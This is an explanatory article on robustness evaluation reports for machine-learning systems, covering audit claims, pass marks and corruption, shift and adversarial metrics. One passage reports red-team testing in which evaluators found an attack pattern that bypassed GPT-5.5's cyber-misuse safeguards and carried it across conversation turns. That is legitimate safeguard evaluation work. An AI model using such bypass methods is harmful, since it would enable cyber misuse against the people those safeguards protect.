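# Robustness evaluation reports for machine-learning systems: contents, readers and use in fixing the system

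## Robustness tests, audits and the report that connects them

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody specifies in advance what it will do with inputs unlike those examples. A robustness evaluation report records how such a system behaves when its inputs or working conditions change, whether by accident or through an attack. Engineers use the report to find what needs repair, and auditors use it to judge whether a company's assurances about the system are accurate.

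A driverless car picking up a wheelchair user needs to know whether the chair is powered or manual, because the two differ in weight and footprint and need different preparation for boarding. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to tell them apart from a photograph. Their best model, ConvNeXt-Tiny, averaged 92.1% accuracy on 194 clean test photographs and 0.892 on macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight and reaches 1 when every answer is right. A model that always answered "manual" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.43. When they blurred the photographs at the strongest setting, ConvNeXt-Tiny's macro-F1 fell to 0.756 if they blurred each picture before shrinking it to the model's input size, and to 0.598 if they blurred it afterwards.

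*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) reports a steeper fall in accuracy for a classifier that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. The classifier got 268 of 270 clean test images right, or 99.26%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya then degraded the same images with blur, brightness changes and random noise, each applied to any given image with a 70% probability. Accuracy fell to 87.78% at the mildest setting, then to 38.52% and 33.70% as the effects grew stronger. Random guessing among six equally common classes would be right about 17% of the time.

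### Robustness and its two forms

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep its behaviour acceptable when specified inputs or operating conditions change. This definition is hard to apply mainly because the literature often leaves "acceptable" and "specified" undefined. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the research, found the notion ill-defined, with each subfield approaching it differently. NIST, the US standards institute, borrows an international definition under which a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". Nobody can test for this until the circumstances are listed. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) fill these gaps with a domain of changes that the model has to withstand and a tolerance level for how far its performance may drop. They expect a much smaller tolerance for a model that supports doctors' decisions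 than for a spam filter.

A model generalises, in the ordinary sense, when it handles new examples from the same source as its training data. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat this as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The source tends to change once a system is in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when snow covers the road signs in a region where it seldom snows, or when a hospital buys a different scanner. The wheelchair experiment probably contained some shift even before any images were blurred, because Ahmed and colleagues trained on 4,362 images from outside their own dataset and used that dataset only for evaluation.

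Natural robustness (some authors write "non-adversarial") is the ability to withstand changes that happen without anyone intending harm, such as noise, sensor wear and distribution shift. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate changes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention noise, too faint for a person to see, that leads a model to label a mole as a malignant tumour. The alteration can also be visible, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face.

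The two forms call for different arithmetic. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the natural kind as an average. They draw a corruption $c$ from a set $C$, apply it to an image $x$, and ask how often the classifier $f$ still returns the correct label $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

For the adversarial kind they take a minimum. Here $\delta$ is the alteration and $b$ is a small budget that limits its size:

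$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly under 99 of 100 equally likely noise patterns. Its average accuracy on that photograph is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker who can find the one pattern that causes an error will use it every time.

The word "robustness" in a report's title doesn't reliably tell readers what the testers measured. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that work on attacks had become so popular that many papers used the word for adversarial robustness alone, while speech researchers were mostly concerned with street noise and background chatter. Results for one kind of robustness may not hold even for a similar kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich also describe earlier experiments in which further training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other blurs.

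### What a test gives and what an audit decides

A robustness test measures how a system behaves under defined changes. It produces observations, such as a macro-F1 of 0.598 for a given model under a given blur. A robustness audit judges whether the available evidence supports a robustness claim, which is a statement that a named system will behave acceptably under stated conditions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It requires the auditor to decide whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective and to state the scope and limits of that decision. Evidence can include logs, monitoring output and development records as well as test results.

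Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya call their experiment with the steel classifier a stress test rather than evidence of factory-level robustness. They do not offer their figures as support for a mill's claim that the inspection system will sort defects reliably on its production line. They write that whether 87.78% is acceptable depends on what false acceptances, false rejections and missed defects cost in the particular application.

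An auditor would also examine the system around the model. The inspection system has a rule that sends a prediction to a person when the model's confidence is below 0.90 or its two best guesses are nearly tied. On the clean test images, the rule caught both of the model's errors but sent 237 of the 270 images to human review. On badly degraded images, the model is wrong more often than right, and the auditor can't tell from the clean-image results how many of those wrong answers would have high confidence and skip review.

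So the evidence doesn't settle the mill's claim. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which describes a procedure for auditing AI companies' descriptions of themselves, allows for this outcome by classing each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. A test score has no equivalent of "unresolved", so a reader who has only the score may well mistake a gap in the evidence for a pass.

People use the word "audit" loosely and disagree about who may do one. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces an ISO definition: a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against audit criteria. ISO lets an organisation audit itself in this way. Aerospace certification is stricter. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), it expects independent external auditors,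 a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from tests at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. The paper reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the surrounding system, and finds large gaps when it compares them with those expectations. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a new way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

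*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. By these definitions, a set of measurements that nobody has compared with a claim or a standard is still an evaluation, even if its publisher calls it an audit.

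### Where the report fits

The report presents the testers' observations to the people who have to judge them. Unlike a benchmark score, it must describe the system, the conditions and the failures in enough detail for someone who was not present to check the work.

A benchmark runs the same tests on many models. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from a standard collection of labelled photographs, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. It is a good way to compare classifiers, but it sets no pass mark, and its severity levels were not chosen to match the conditions at a particular site, such as a steel mill.

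A score alone also doesn't show how the testers produced it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, argue that implementation details which readers cannot see in the reported numbers can manufacture an audit's conclusions. In what they call a small case study, they applied their six-point check to their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two openly available language models, and no result qualified as confirmatory. The wheelchair classifier has the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone who reads only "macro-F1 under four-pixel blur" cannot know whether to expect 0.756 or 0.598. NIST asks for accuracy figures to come with realistic test sets and details of the test method, and a report can include both.

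A developer's general documentation, best known in the form of the model card, introduces the model to anyone who might use it and may cover robustness in a few lines. A robustness report has a much narrower scope and must include its evidence.

Several groups use the report, and they want different things from it. The developer builds or trains the system. The deployer uses it in practice and may never have trained a model. An internal auditor works for the organisation and checks the system but did not build it. An external auditor comes from outside the organisation and judges the evidence against stated criteria. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law on the system's use.

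One company can both develop and deploy a system, but more often several companies form a chain. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, compares this to finance, where payroll processors and their customers rely on one another's audited statements. Brundage and colleagues, writing about companies that build the most capable AI systems, think outsiders are right to distrust firms "checking their own homework". They also want every audit finding to come with the conditions under which it stays valid, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a correct finding misleading within days.

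Robustness evaluation reports draw on fields that developed separately. Davis and colleagues recount that aerospace engineers have audited how components fit together since the 1960s, and this side of software testing supplied the habit of tying each test to a requirement. Security research contributed the practice of testing a system against an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe a series of published defences against adversarial examples that new attacks quickly defeated, which is a reason to distrust any defence tested only by its inventors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes algorithm auditing, in the narrow sense, as feeding a system different inputs and examining its outputs, often to look for unlawful discrimination. In 2020 Raji and colleagues extended auditing inside the company with a five-stage process that runs from setting the scope to reflecting on the findings.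 The merger of these fields is recent and incomplete. Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew from them 43 requirements for a robustness-auditing framework, to which a survey of 128 practitioners added one more, about components from outside suppliers. They found no earlier study that had done this, and they have not yet evaluated how well the requirements work in a real audit.

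### Why "the model is robust" cannot be audited

Suppose the developer of the wheelchair classifier writes that it "is robust to blur". An auditor asks for the evidence and receives the macro-F1 scores that Ahmed and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt-Tiny:

| Blur strength (pixels) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur before shrinking the image | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.814 | 0.756 |
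| Blur after shrinking the image | 0.892 | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.739 | 0.598 |

The auditor needs a pass mark, a minimum score fixed before testing. If it is 0.70 (an invented figure), the model passes at four pixels when the blur comes before the shrinking and fails when it comes after. If it is 0.80, the model fails at four pixels in either order, and the outcome at two pixels depends on the order. The developer's sentence is consistent with all of these outcomes.

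Resizing explains part of the difference between the rows. Shrinking a picture from 640 pixels on its longer side to 224 also shrinks a four-pixel blur to about 1.4 pixels, and the upper row's 0.756 falls between the lower row's scores for one and two pixels. The upper row more closely matches an out-of-focus lens, which blurs the scene before any software resizes it. The lower row suits a fault introduced later, in the processing. The developer has to say which of these "blur" was meant to cover. An auditor can check "a macro-F1 of at least 0.70 under a four-pixel blur applied before resizing" against the table in a few seconds, but "robust to blur" doesn't specify which score or row to check.

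## Stating the claim that the tests must support

An auditor who receives the claim "robust to blur" has to ask the developer questions, most of which apply to any system. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. For the wheelchair classifier, the target is macro-F1 and the modifier is the sharpness of the photograph. Like Ben Braiek and Khomh, Freiesleben and Grote want limits stated for both the target and the modifier.

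For an audit, someone also has to write down which system and version the claim covers, what the system is for, what the claim leaves out and which later changes would make it lapse.

### The parts of a claim

Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a 2025 competition from a French research programme, required entrants to build a classifier for photographs of weld seams on Renault car bodies. A human operator currently inspects the welds. The classifier should clear the sound ones, flag the defective ones and answer "unknown" when it can't tell, so that the operator has fewer photographs to check. The organisers also listed the conditions it must handle: a range of brightness, blur from production-line vibration, seams rotated by up to 10 degrees and parts shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Anything outside those limits should get "unknown" and go to the operator.

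A claim first identifies the exact system and version. If developers give only a product name, even honest ones may report figures from a model tested in March while the plant runs one retrained in April.

Intended use comes next, and Owotogbe and colleagues want it to cover the task, the expected users, the model's role in the decision and the uses that fall outside the assessment. If Renault removed the operator, the same classifier with the same scores would release car bodies by itself. A reader who doesn't know the intended use could easily assume that the test results also cover use without an operator.

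The claim must also specify the behaviour that the testers measure. Only 500 of the 22,851 photographs in the Renault dataset show a defective weld. A program that always answered "OK" would be right on 97.8% of the photographs but never find a defect, so "remains accurate" is close to worthless here unless the developer specifies a measure that such a program would fail.

Leaving the test conditions out of the claim causes problems when the system is used at a new site. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. If the developers had stated the lighting they tested under, the clinics might have spotted the problem before installing the system.

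Readers need exclusions to know which inputs the evidence doesn't cover, and vague exclusions are hard to apply. The Renault organisers informally treated a photograph as part of the operating domain if the weld was "sufficiently visible". Entrants sent in particular photographs and asked whether they qualified. To score whether a classifier recognises unsuitable photographs, Confiance AI had chosen examples that people would find unambiguous, either clear or very hard to see. Those examples provide little evidence about the doubtful photographs in between.

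Even numerical limits can cause problems if two documents disagree about them. Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* sets out tests that rotate the photographs by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 20 pixels. The competition's description limits rotation to 10 degrees and shifts to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. A classifier that fails at 25 degrees therefore loses points on photographs outside its stated domain, and the tests don't check shifts between 20 and about 100 pixels, which the domain includes.

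The last part is the list of changes that would make the claim lapse. Owotogbe and colleagues mention retraining, changes in deployment, newly discovered attacks and changes to protective measures, among others. At a weld station the list might include a new lamp. Without it, people go on citing the claim after the thing it described has gone. (What a reassessment involves comes later, with repairs and retests.)

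### Where the conditions come from

For natural changes, the best source is the record of conditions the system has already operated in. A plant can measure how blurred and dark the photographs from its own line get over several months, then look separately at those that the operator or the software misjudged. The risk-management rules in *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act similarly require the provider of a high-risk system to consider the system's intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse and data gathered after the product reaches the market.

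Records contain only what has happened so far. A plant that has run only in summer has no photographs from a cold, damp morning. People who know the production line have to add such cases from experience, preferably while the test plan is still a draft.

It helps to work from physical causes. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes software that imitates particular faults: motion blur for a vibrating camera, defocus blur for a lens that has drifted, and missing lines of pixels for a failing sensor. A tester who knows that the production line vibrates can measure the vibration and set the blur to match. The Renault organisers instead set their upper limit by increasing the blur until a person could no longer see the weld. That limit shows how much blur makes the task impossible for people, but not how much the production line causes, and a second team judging by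 eye would probably choose a different limit.

Conditions also occur together. The Renault protocol scores blur, brightness, rotation and shift one at a time, and good results on each wouldn't support a claim about a photograph that is both blurred and dark.

For attacks, the conditions come from a threat model, which sets out the developer's assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. Suppose a supplier wants a bad seam to pass inspection. If the supplier can only mark the metal, the tester needs physical marks that still work when the angle and lighting change. A contractor with access to the plant's network could instead alter individual pixels, and might have a copy of the model to practise on. The limit $b$ on the size of an alteration, in the previous section's worst-case formula, specifies only one part of a threat model.

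Without a threat model, the claim that a system "resists attack" is nearly impossible to refute, because the developer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Readers also can't tell whether the system passed because its defence was strong or because the attacker made little effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin with a requirement and say which attackers and assumptions it covers. For example, a company's usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyber attacks with its model. Following this advice, the company would restate the rule as a requirement that its safeguards must prevent users from doing so, which a tester can check by trying to get past the safeguards.

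### The pass mark

A pass mark can be, for example, a minimum accuracy, a maximum change in the output or a maximum probability of error. Somebody has to set it before the tests, because almost any results will meet some threshold chosen afterwards.

Awadid and Robert make a stated requirement a prerequisite of their procedure, which Confiance.ai's partners have tried on weld inspection and other industrial tasks. The requirement must give the largest tolerable deviation at a certain intensity of disturbance. If a model narrowly fails the requirement, the tester may later lower the intensity until it passes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the requirement allows a loss of five percentage points at blur severity 3, and the model loses six points there and four at severity 2. "The model tolerates severity 2" is true and possibly useful, but it is a weaker claim than the original one,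 which failed, so the report has to give both results.

The Renault competition's *Terms & Conditions* let the organisers adjust the scoring formula until the start of the development phase, the only phase that counted towards the ranking. The published timetable gave the start date as 14 April 2025. On 13 June the organisers made the F1 score their main measure of performance and robustness in place of precision, which ignores the cases that a model fails to flag. Unless the timetable had slipped, this was two months into the development phase. The organisers had decent reasons for the change, since they were responding to feedback from the warm-up, and they checked the new ranking on made-up entries such as one that always answers "OK". A late change like this does limited damage if the report dates it, explains it and also gives the result under the old rule.

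The right number depends on what errors cost, so the people who know the costs should set it. The Renault protocol assigns a cost of 3,000 to a defective weld that the classifier passes, and 30 to a sound weld that it flags. An answer of "unknown" costs 41 if the weld is defective and 20 if it is sound, and correctly passing a sound weld costs 0.4. Let $p$ be the probability that a weld is defective. Passing it and sending it to the operator cost the same when

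$$3000p + 0.4(1-p) = 41p + 20(1-p)$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.0066. If more than roughly one in 150 of the welds that the classifier passes are defective, it would be cheaper to send them all to the operator. This could serve as a pass mark (it leaves out the extra weight that the protocol gives to some seams). The model's developer couldn't have derived it from the model alone.

Somebody still has to decide that a missed defect costs 3,000, which is mostly a judgement about safety. Owotogbe and colleagues want technical, domain, legal and organisational experts involved before the criteria are fixed. The developer can advise on what is feasible but benefits from a low pass mark, so the deployer, who bears the consequences of errors, is usually better placed to approve it. The AI Act doesn't set the number either. It requires testers to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds"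 suited to the intended purpose, and somebody must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

### The boundary of the tested system

Testers often test more than the model. Besides the model, a weld inspection system includes a camera, a lamp, software that compresses and resizes the photograph, a rule for when to ask for help, and the person who answers. The wheelchair scores already showed how much resizing can matter.

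The boundary is wider still for a language model that works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for the structure around the model that lets it do this: prompts, tools, memory, control code and rules for retrying. A model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks its progress but not in a simpler one. (The validity checks cover how a harness can distort a score.) Filters and monitors also belong on the list. The AI Security Institute asks developers to list the safeguards they plan to use in the deployed system, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other protections working over time.

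A developer may still make a claim about the model alone, and this is often the sensible place to begin, as long as the wording makes that scope clear. The claim becomes misleading if the developer tests the bare model but describes the product, or tests the product with its filters on but reports what the model can't do.

Some of the parts come from other companies. For example, a weld classifier might be built on a network that another firm trained, and run on a rented cloud service. Owotogbe and colleagues say the auditor should identify such dependencies, work out how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. They point to two kinds of inventory. A software bill of materials lists software components and their dependencies. An AI bill of materials also lists models, datasets, configurations and where each came from.

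An auditor can use an inventory to find dependencies that nobody thought to mention. If a supplier later announces a fault in one version of an image library, the plant can look up which of its systems use that version and which claims are now in doubt. But an inventory lists only which parts are present, so it is not evidence that any of them works well.

If the supplier won't allow an inspection, the auditor can still test the assembled system from outside. The auditor can cut the connection to the supplier's service, or delay its replies, and see what the rest of the system does. Third-party validation adds some evidence if it covers the same version and similar conditions. The auditor may then conclude that the whole system, with that version of the supplier's part, met its pass mark under the conditions tested, but not that the part is robust in other systems or that the result will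 hold after the supplier's next update. When the supplier can change the part without notice, the safest wording limits the conclusion to the dates of the test.

### Three kinds of claim in OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published a playbook in May 2026 for outside evaluators of the most capable models. It sorts their claims into three types (capability, safeguard performance and comparison), and each type needs a different test.

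A capability claim is a claim that a system can do a certain kind of task when the setup brings out its best credible performance. The evaluator should therefore use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. OpenAI cites tests of hacking skill by the AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. The report should describe a score from a capability test as a lower bound, because the system may have failed some tasks only because the evaluator didn't try hard enough to bring out its best performance.

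For safeguard performance, the claim is that the protections are sufficient against a given attack or misuse. Of the three claims, this is the closest to a robustness claim as defined here. The evaluator needs to test with the strongest credible attack that the threat model allows, including any software the attacker would write. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that carried the pattern from one turn of the conversation to the next. Testing with clever prompts alone could have supported only a much narrower claim. OpenAI also warns that testing with a budget far beyond the attacker's means overstates the danger.

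The tests in a comparison must support the claim that one system outperforms another under the same conditions. The tasks, scoring and budget must stay fixed, as must the harness or a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, follows this practice and re-evaluated models when it moved to new testing software. However, a shared harness may lack a feature that one system needs, so the winner's score doesn't show the most that either system can do.

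OpenAI is a developer advising its own evaluators, and it asks them to include a baseline run in its coding agent, Codex, when they test its models' capabilities. Even so, the way the playbook matches claims to setups seems sound. The playbook leaves open how to test a model's tendency to misbehave unprompted. It also has no category for an industrial classifier that has to cope with ordinary vibration, but the same reasoning applies, so the test has to reproduce the conditions stated in the claim.

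### The claim for the weld classifier

The weld classifier that supplies the numbers from here on is invented, and so is its plant. It has no connection with Renault's data. Its claim is that at motion-blur severity 3, accuracy is at least 90% overall and at least 80% for each camera, judged by the lower end of a 95% interval. Written out in parts, it looks like this:

| Part of the claim | Wording in the invented example |
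|---|---|
| System and version | Version 1 of the classifier, with the software that resizes the photographs. The cameras and the inspector are outside the boundary |
| Intended use | Sorting photographs of welds into sound and defective before a human inspector checks them |
| Behaviour measured | Accuracy, on a test set with roughly equal numbers of sound and defective welds from each camera |
| Conditions | Motion blur at severity 3 on a five-step scale, applied before resizing, with the settings for each step written into the test plan |
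| Pass mark | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 90% overall and at least 80% for each camera |
| Exclusions | Deliberate attacks, stronger blur, blur combined with poor light, and cameras or weld types absent from the test set |
| Changes that end the claim | Retraining, new resizing software, a different camera or lamp, or a faster production line |

The plant's quality manager signs the claim before anyone runs a test. The claim sets a separate pass mark for each camera because the system could misjudge most photographs from one badly mounted camera while its results on the others kept the average up.

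The interval is a range of plausible values for the true accuracy, and it accounts for chance in the selection of test photographs. The method used to calculate it would produce a range containing the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. A classifier that labelled 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly would score exactly 90% but still fail, because the lower end of its interval would be about 88%.

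The claim uses accuracy, which counts a missed defect and a false alarm as equally bad, but the Renault protocol assigns them costs that differ by a factor of 100. A real plant would want to fix this, and a second pass mark for the share of defective welds that the classifier misses would do so. The example omits it to keep the arithmetic short.

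## Measuring robustness and reporting the numbers

The claim for the weld classifier is about motion blur, so the testers have to blur photographs and count how many the classifier gets right. A claim about a second factory or a dishonest supplier would need a different test. The tests fall into four families: corrupted inputs, shifted data, adversarial attacks and guarantees.

### Corrupted inputs

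A corruption test starts with labelled inputs. Software adds a fault such as blur or noise at a set severity, and the tester counts how often the model still gives the correct answer. Accuracy under corruption is

$$A_{c,s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(c_s(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $x_i$ is one of them, $y_i$ is its correct label and $f$ is the classifier. The function $c_s$ applies corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) averages this figure over all corruption types and severities to give each model in its public ranking a single score.

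Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} \qquad\qquad mCE^f = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} CE_c^f$$

$E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, which is one minus the accuracy above. $CE_c^f$ is the corruption error for one type, and the mean corruption error, $mCE$, averages it over the set $C$ of 15 types. A lower $mCE$ is better. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%.

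ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), which accounts for much of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term in both sums. Suppose one model's error rate rises from 40% to 50% under blur and another's rises from 10% to 40%. The second model has the better corruption error but the worse relative score, because its error rate rose by 30 points rather than 10. By the relative measure, networks became slightly less robust from AlexNet to ResNet, even though their mCE improved. A report should give the clean error rate beside either score. It should also state whether the developer trained the model on the same corruptions, as Hendrycks and Dietterich ask, because such training makes a good score less informative about other faults.

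Researchers still use these tests on current models. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes Meta's image model of that name, claims the best corruption robustness among the models it compares. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found that enlarging a picture by resampling, or distorting its geometry mildly, could lower scores by up to 34 percentage points, though the models often coped with severe noise and compression. On one set of questions, frosted-glass blur at low severity lowered scores by 8 points, more than some other corruptions did at high severity. Severity 3 of one corruption is therefore not comparable with severity 3 of another, so a report has to give the physical settings for each severity level.

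Accuracy on clean images doesn't predict these losses well. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, and a study of 84 models in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the part that processes the image. A plant that replaces its classifier with a more accurate one would therefore have to repeat the blur test.

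At the highest severity levels, a test may no longer measure the model at all. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, and a classifier can hardly be expected to recognize an object that isn't visible.

An average over corruptions can also hide a serious weakness. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested DeiT-S, a small image classifier, with part of its computation trimmed to save time. The classifier averaged 42.2% over 12 corruptions at the highest severity but scored 15.5% with bit errors, the kind of damage a faulty cable might cause. The average also gives every corruption the same weight, however often each occurs in use. A plant whose photographs are often blurred and never foggy would do better to use the blur figure than the mean.

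### Shifted data

A shift test uses real inputs collected under different conditions, such as at another plant, in a later season or with a new scanner, because software can add only faults that a tester has thought of. People label these inputs, and the tester compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the original test set.

Ben Braiek and Khomh describe several ways to combine the two accuracies. The simplest is a ratio:

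$$R = \frac{A_{\text{shift}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The ratio of accuracy on the new data to accuracy on the original data is 0.90 for a classifier that falls from 90% to 81%, and 0.95 for one that falls from 60% to 57%. The second classifier scores higher, although it makes more than twice as many errors on the new data.

Effective robustness allows for this by comparing a model with its peers:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

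The function $\beta$ is a trend line through the results of many independent models, and it predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy. If models that score 80% on the original data typically score 60% on the new data, a model that scores 80% and then 66% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Relative robustness is the shifted accuracy after an attempt to improve the model minus the shifted accuracy before it. Ben Braiek and Khomh want both measures to be positive.

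Better models tend to improve on old and new data together, so a raw gain is hard to interpret. *DINOv3* reports gains over its predecessor of 10% on artistic renditions of familiar objects, 6% on sketches and 13% on household objects in unusual positions. These are real improvements for anyone who has to classify such images. But readers also need a trend line of other models' scores on old and new data to judge whether the model is more robust than its general quality would predict. *DINOv3* also marks some figures from earlier work as not directly comparable with its own because they come from a slightly different test procedure, a warning that readers of ordinary test reports need too.

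MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), advising the US Department of Defense, distinguishes the size of a test set from its diversity. More samples from the same source reduce the random variation in the estimate, but they don't correct for conditions the set leaves out. For example, ten thousand photographs from one summer give a precise estimate of accuracy in summer but not in winter. The laboratory also suggests measuring performance on subsets of the test data, which helps when nobody knows how common each condition will be in use.

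Separate results for subsets of the data are essential when a claim covers every condition. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for the EU's aviation safety agency, describes a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions. The system's target is a word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent or speaking speed. Suppose it gets 8% of words wrong for most controllers but 25% for those with one accent, who supply a tenth of the speech. The overall error rate is 9.7%, which meets the target even though the rate for that accent is far above it.

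A shift test doesn't show why accuracy fell. A second plant may have a different lamp, camera and type of steel, and any of them could be the cause. The test also covers only the places that supplied data. Lincoln Laboratory's definition of robustness requires graceful degradation as the data move further from the training set, and a tester needs several data sets at different distances to check for this.

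### Adversarial attacks

In an attack test, a program searches for the most damaging change to each input within a fixed budget. The result is robust accuracy, the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes:

$$A_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

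Here $\delta$ is the change, $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and $p$ sets how the tester measures the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any pixel value. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes add up. The minimum is 1 only if no permitted change makes the classifier fail. Croce and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for tiny pictures and $\varepsilon = 4/255$ for ordinary photographs, both with $p = \infty$, so each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, can change by at most 8 or 4 respectively.

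Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so testers run attacks, which can miss changes to an input that would make the model fail. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and how close it is depends on the attacks. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs for which the earlier attacks failed.

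*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four image classifiers trained on adversarial examples. All four were tested on the same 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is an attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error.

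| Classifier | Clean accuracy | After 100 steps of PGD | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

A tester who stopped after PGD would have overstated ResNet-101's robust accuracy by at least 4.3 points. With 1,000 photographs, each AutoAttack figure has a 95% interval of roughly 3 points either way, so Swin-L's lead over ConvNeXt-L could be due to chance. Both models were tested on the same photographs, so comparing their results photograph by photograph would give a more precise estimate of the difference.

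Models that resist attack are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the most robust model got 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model got 99.5% on clean images. On full-size photographs, the robust models trailed ordinary models of the same design by 8.5 points on average. A deployer who sees only the robust model's two figures can't tell how much accuracy was lost in making it robust, so Bunzel wants reports to include an ordinary model for reference.

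A score under one budget also doesn't carry over when change is measured another way. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several measures and found that the worst-case gap averaged 23.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how large the budget should be. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector catches nearly all images altered that much. This is a good objection if the deployed system has a detector and the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who does know can attack the detector too, so the tester should include it in the tested system. Croce and colleagues instead chose their budgets so that the correct label should stay the same for any change within them. The tester has to decide in the threat model which consideration matters for a given claim.

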